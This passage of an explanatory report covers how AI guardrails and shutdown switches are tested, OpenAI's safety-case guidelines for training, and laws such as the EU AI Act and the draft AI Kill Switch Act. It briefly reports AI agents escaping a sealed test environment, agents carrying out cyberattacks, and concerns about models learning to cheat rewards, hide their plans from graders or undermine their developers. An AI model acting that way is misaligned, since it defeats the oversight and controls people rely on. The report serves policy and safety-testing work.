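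A fixed review date is a useful backstop in case nobody recognises a change as important. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework, which covers OpenAI's most capable models, requires the company to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports need an update. OpenAI must also revise a report when further training changes a model's capabilities or when new integrations increase the risk.

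### Who should test, and with which cases?

The developers who built the guardrail can test it fastest and know where it is fragile. But they tend to seed the violations they thought of while building it, so the test can miss the same violations the guardrail does. This is another common cause, and it can make a weak control look strong.

A separate team inside the shop reduces this problem if its manager has no stake in the release date. Outside testers are more independent but often have less access. The METR employee who found new gaps in Anthropic's monitoring had three weeks for the work. A small shop could reasonably have its developers run the automatic tests for every change, have another employee choose the seeded cases and lead the drills, and hire an outside team once a year.

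Test sets also become less reliable with use. Each time a developer fixes the guardrail after seeing which cases it missed, the set becomes a little more like training material. Suppose that over a year the guardrail goes from catching 190 of the 200 seeded drafts to catching 198, but it catches only 180 of 200 new ones. Its 99% score on the old set then mostly reflects how well the developers know that set.

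The shop can keep 50 cases unchanged to compare results over time, and replace 50 of the other 150 every four months so that none of those stays in the set for more than a year. New cases can come from real incidents and from the gaps that outside testers find. The person who chooses the cases should tell the developers the miss rate for each rule but withhold the drafts until the shop removes them from the set.

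### Putting the evidence into a safety case

By now the shop has a folder of test reports, each with its own conditions and expiry date. It can use them to build a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for developers of the most advanced models.

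The refund shop might start with the claim that, on average, fewer than one unsafe draft a day takes effect. It then needs evidence for each step:

| Claim | Evidence | Expires when |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces about 10 unsafe drafts a day | staff found 10 in a random sample of 10,000 | the supplier updates the model |
| Every draft goes through the guardrail | all payments and replies match a verdict | a developer adds a route |
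| The guardrail misses at most 9% of unsafe drafts | it caught 190 of 200 seeded drafts | the refund policy changes |

Finding 10 unsafe drafts in 10,000 is compatible with a true average of up to 18 a day. The claim seems to hold at 10 a day, since 10 times 9% is 0.9, but not at 18, which gives 1.6. Using the worst end of both ranges is pessimistic, but it shows the shop where more evidence would help. The argument also depends on the seeded drafts resembling the real unsafe ones, and the shop should defend that assumption openly in the safety case.

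### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and later incidents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for training its most advanced models. The guidelines call for structured safety documents, called safety cases, before any reinforcement learning run for these models continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The guidelines have three parts.

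The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating and keep its written reasoning from the automated graders, so that it doesn't learn to hide its plans. The article adds that they should attack their own sealed environments with versions of the model taken from the training run, and store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

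The operational part covers who has authority over a training run. The research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the safety case, and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The last part covers investigations of misaligned behaviour, including root causes and public disclosure.

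OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that meeting every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about enumerating risks, and wants an attempt at harmful behaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. His doubt fits the definition of a safety case, because a list of good practices describes what a company does without showing why that is enough. For example, the list includes a monitor and a sealed environment, but a safety case would also need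 evidence of how often they fail together.

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he sees the company's culture of rushing from launch to launch as the main problem, and says new rules alone are not enough. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, staff could write a safety case to justify a decision managers have already made.

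By 18 November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. At each stage, the company assesses whether the combined protections are enough. Later that autumn, OpenAI proposed that all companies should prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold, but did not specify who would enforce this.

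OpenAI has also let outsiders examine some of the evidence. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors could detect reasoning about doing so. Another, Transluce, will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

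Apollo will publish its findings, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details but not conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. However, thezvi argues that the access falls well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so outsiders still have to rely on the company's claim that a veto or an automatic pause works as the guidelines describe.

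## Which laws and standards require these tests?

A law can require that a safety control exists, that someone tests it, or that an outsider verifies the result. If the law only requires the refund shop to have a kill switch, the shop still complies when the only person who can use the switch has lost her login. A required test would reveal the problem, and an outside check would reveal whether the shop had skipped the test.

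Having a safety control can do little good if nobody uses it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell on an escalator and got caught in the steps. The escalator had a marked stop button, as the law requires, but riders walked past for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it. The man died ten days later.

Few rules for AI go even that far. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies and found binding rules on stopping AI systems in only seven. Even these can have gaps. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. But the responsible minister can only recommend that developers build a shutdown function, so an agency could order the shutdown of a system that doesn't have one.

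### How trading firms have to test their stop functions

Electronic trading has had stricter rules for years. Under EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. Once a year it must test its systems and controls, including this cancellation function, with twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. It must also test its emergency plans every year and be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

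The stress tests must not affect live trading, so a firm can pass them in a copy of its system. Its risk managers write a report on the results, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and senior managers approve it. The risk managers and auditors are independent of the traders but are still part of the firm.

In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's trading software ran out of control in 2012, so an annual review does not guarantee that the controls will work.

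### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. The refund assistant probably isn't one. Three articles matter most for safety controls:

| Article | What the provider must do | What this means for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | manage the system's risks | tests before launch, against measures and thresholds set in advance |
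| 14 | let people interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | no separate drill |
| 15 | make the system resilient to errors and faults, for example with backup plans | no separate drill |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires tests to show that a high-risk system meets the other requirements for such systems, so a provider that installs a stop button must also test it. But the Act doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop or how often the test must be repeated. Providers can meet Article 15 with a backup plan or by other means.

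Perez points out that the Act also does not define a safe state. Suppose the refund assistant's program has stopped, but 313 wrong refunds are still waiting at the bank. A provider could call this a safe state because the assistant is doing nothing more, even though the shop is still losing money.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union set two new dates:

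- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring
- 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, or is itself such a product

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before these dates can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a hiring system launched in November 2027 could stay in use for years without the stop function that Article 14 requires.

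Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently fall under the scheme for outside assessors. For the others, providers assess their own systems. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, but Perez notes that the Act gives no public authority the power to press the stop button itself.

### A ban that depends on guardrails

The Digital Omnibus also contains a rule on guardrails, which bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban takes effect sooner, on 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

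The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The law's preamble names guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk, including when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

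A provider can hardly demonstrate this without measuring how often its guardrail misses, both on fixed cases and against people who adapt to the guardrail. This comes close to a duty to run seeded and adaptive tests. But the preamble gives no number for "sufficiently", so a provider with a 5% miss rate can't tell from the law whether it complies. The preamble also only helps to interpret the law and creates no duties of its own.

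Producing some of the bad cases for a test may itself be a crime. The preamble mentions testing a system for compliance as one activity that may be lawful if national law provides a defence. A tester would have to check each country's law first.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It had one cosponsor and went to a subcommittee, and Perez reported in October that it had not become law.

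Lieu's office posted a draft dated ten days before the introduction. It covers companies that offer others an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. That excludes the refund shop but could include its supplier. A covered company would have to maintain the ability to

- stop the model from producing output
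- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut down the system.

The draft does not require shutdown rehearsals or set a maximum time for stopping a system, and Perez's account of the introduced bill mentions neither. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the government would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's records. The first outside check of a shutdown switch could therefore come after a real emergency, too late to prevent harm from an undetected fault in the switch.

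The penalties would still give companies a reason to test. A company that violates the law could pay up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the rules on emergency orders. If its switch didn't work, it would presumably have broken the duty to maintain the shutdown capability. The government would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, which could include drills.

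The bill is less strict about fallbacks. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider measures short of a full shutdown, such as slowing a system down (throttling) or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The summary from Congressman Lieu's office says the bill would require companies to be able to throttle a system, but the draft only lists throttling among the measures the Secretary would have to consider.

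The draft also excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could leave out some of the worst recent cases. The Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion would have covered it. The government could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had escaped from theirs.

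### Voluntary standards

US federal guidance on stopping AI systems is voluntary for now. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* calls for organisations to have mechanisms to override or deactivate systems that don't work as intended. In September 2026, the US president and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends internal controls and an outside auditor but, according to Perez, doesn't mention halting a system. A company could therefore follow the accord and pass its audit without testing its kill switch.

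Some older, general engineering standards are more demanding. NIST's control SI-6 requires an organisation to verify that its safety functions work, and IEC 61508 ties a control's reliability to how often someone tests it.

Company policies also contain little about stopping a model that is already running. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying or halting a model's development or deployment in some circumstances. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* comes closer to what the refund shop needs, because it requires the company's developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off its features, and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. That estimate resembles a time to stop, but only a drill would show whether it is right.

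### California's recommendations

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order after a series of incidents with AI agents. Random Lengths News reports that he asked a panel of experts how companies and the state could make sure dangerous models can be shut down. He also told state agencies to speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

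The panel's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to CalMatters, it recommends requiring developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Independent auditors would test models at every stage of training, development and use.

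Together, these recommendations would cover all three requirements: a stop function, a test and an outside check. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own. A METR employee had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies to get more work.

Much would depend on what counts as a demonstration. Pressing a button on a prepared system while officials watch would show as little as ServiceNow's demonstration on stage. An unannounced drill on the live system, with work in progress and a time limit, would show far more. The panel looked only at catastrophic risks, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A faulty refund assistant would be far below that threshold.

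The recommendations are not law. California's legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". In the same week as the report, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, the risk of paying damages could make companies test their controls even if no law requires it.

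### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez also studied what happens when AI systems cause harm. He started from 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and used 80 of them to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only a minor part, which left 1,213:

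| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible in principle, but nobody had built the technology | 126 |

Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. In about a third of these, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from government agencies, courts, platforms or cloud providers, and companies that withdrew their own products.

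In 506 of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but missing, what was missing was the authority to stop the system. This might suggest that lawmakers should worry more about who may stop a system than about whether the switch works, but the result depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as legal gaps, although he also recorded that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance.

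The result is reversed for agents, where the technology was missing in 30 of 35 incidents. This supports rules that require a working stop function. But 23 of those 30 incidents involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about systems like the refund assistant.

The classifications are also uncertain. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system (Cohen's kappa 0.46). In only 60% did they agree on whether a stop would have been feasible (kappa 0.32). Perez has no agreement figure for whether a gap was legal or technical. He rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five.

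The 80% figure probably makes it seem rarer than it is for people to stop harmful systems, because the database is less likely to include cases where a stop quietly prevented harm. Perez also didn't count a company withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, for example, only a stop by an automatic system that recognised the danger in time would have counted.

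### Objections to mandatory switches

A mandatory kill switch could disrupt services that depend on the model. A US export-control order in June 2026 showed how this can happen. It required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so on 12 June it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

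If the refund shop's assistant had run on Fable 5 and the shop had no second model, its staff could have handled 3,800 of the about 190,000 requests that would have arrived in that time. Lawmakers have recognised this problem. California's SB 1047 bill would have required developers to consider the risk to critical infrastructure before a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct the Secretary to consider the same risk when writing the rules.

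This is a good argument against a law that requires only a single switch for all users. It is weaker against switches in general, because a company that can suspend one group of users doesn't have to cut off everyone. Testing each setting would have shown, before the order arrived, that Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality. A shutdown law gives businesses that depend on a model another reason to test their own fallbacks.

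Another objection is that a kill switch gives attackers a new target. Someone who steals its credentials or forges a government order could shut down thousands of services at once, and the draft AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require companies to protect the switch against this. But the law would add little new risk for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because the company can already turn the model off. The draft also leaves the switch with the company, which carries out the government's order. A switch built into every AI chip, or one that officials could operate directly, would be a much more attractive target. Whichever design is used, testers should include forged orders in their drills and check that staff confirm an order through a second channel without losing much time.

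Finally, officials could order a shutdown without good reason. Anthropic objected to the June order because the flaw behind it was narrow and already known, and other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. Under the draft bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company got an answer.
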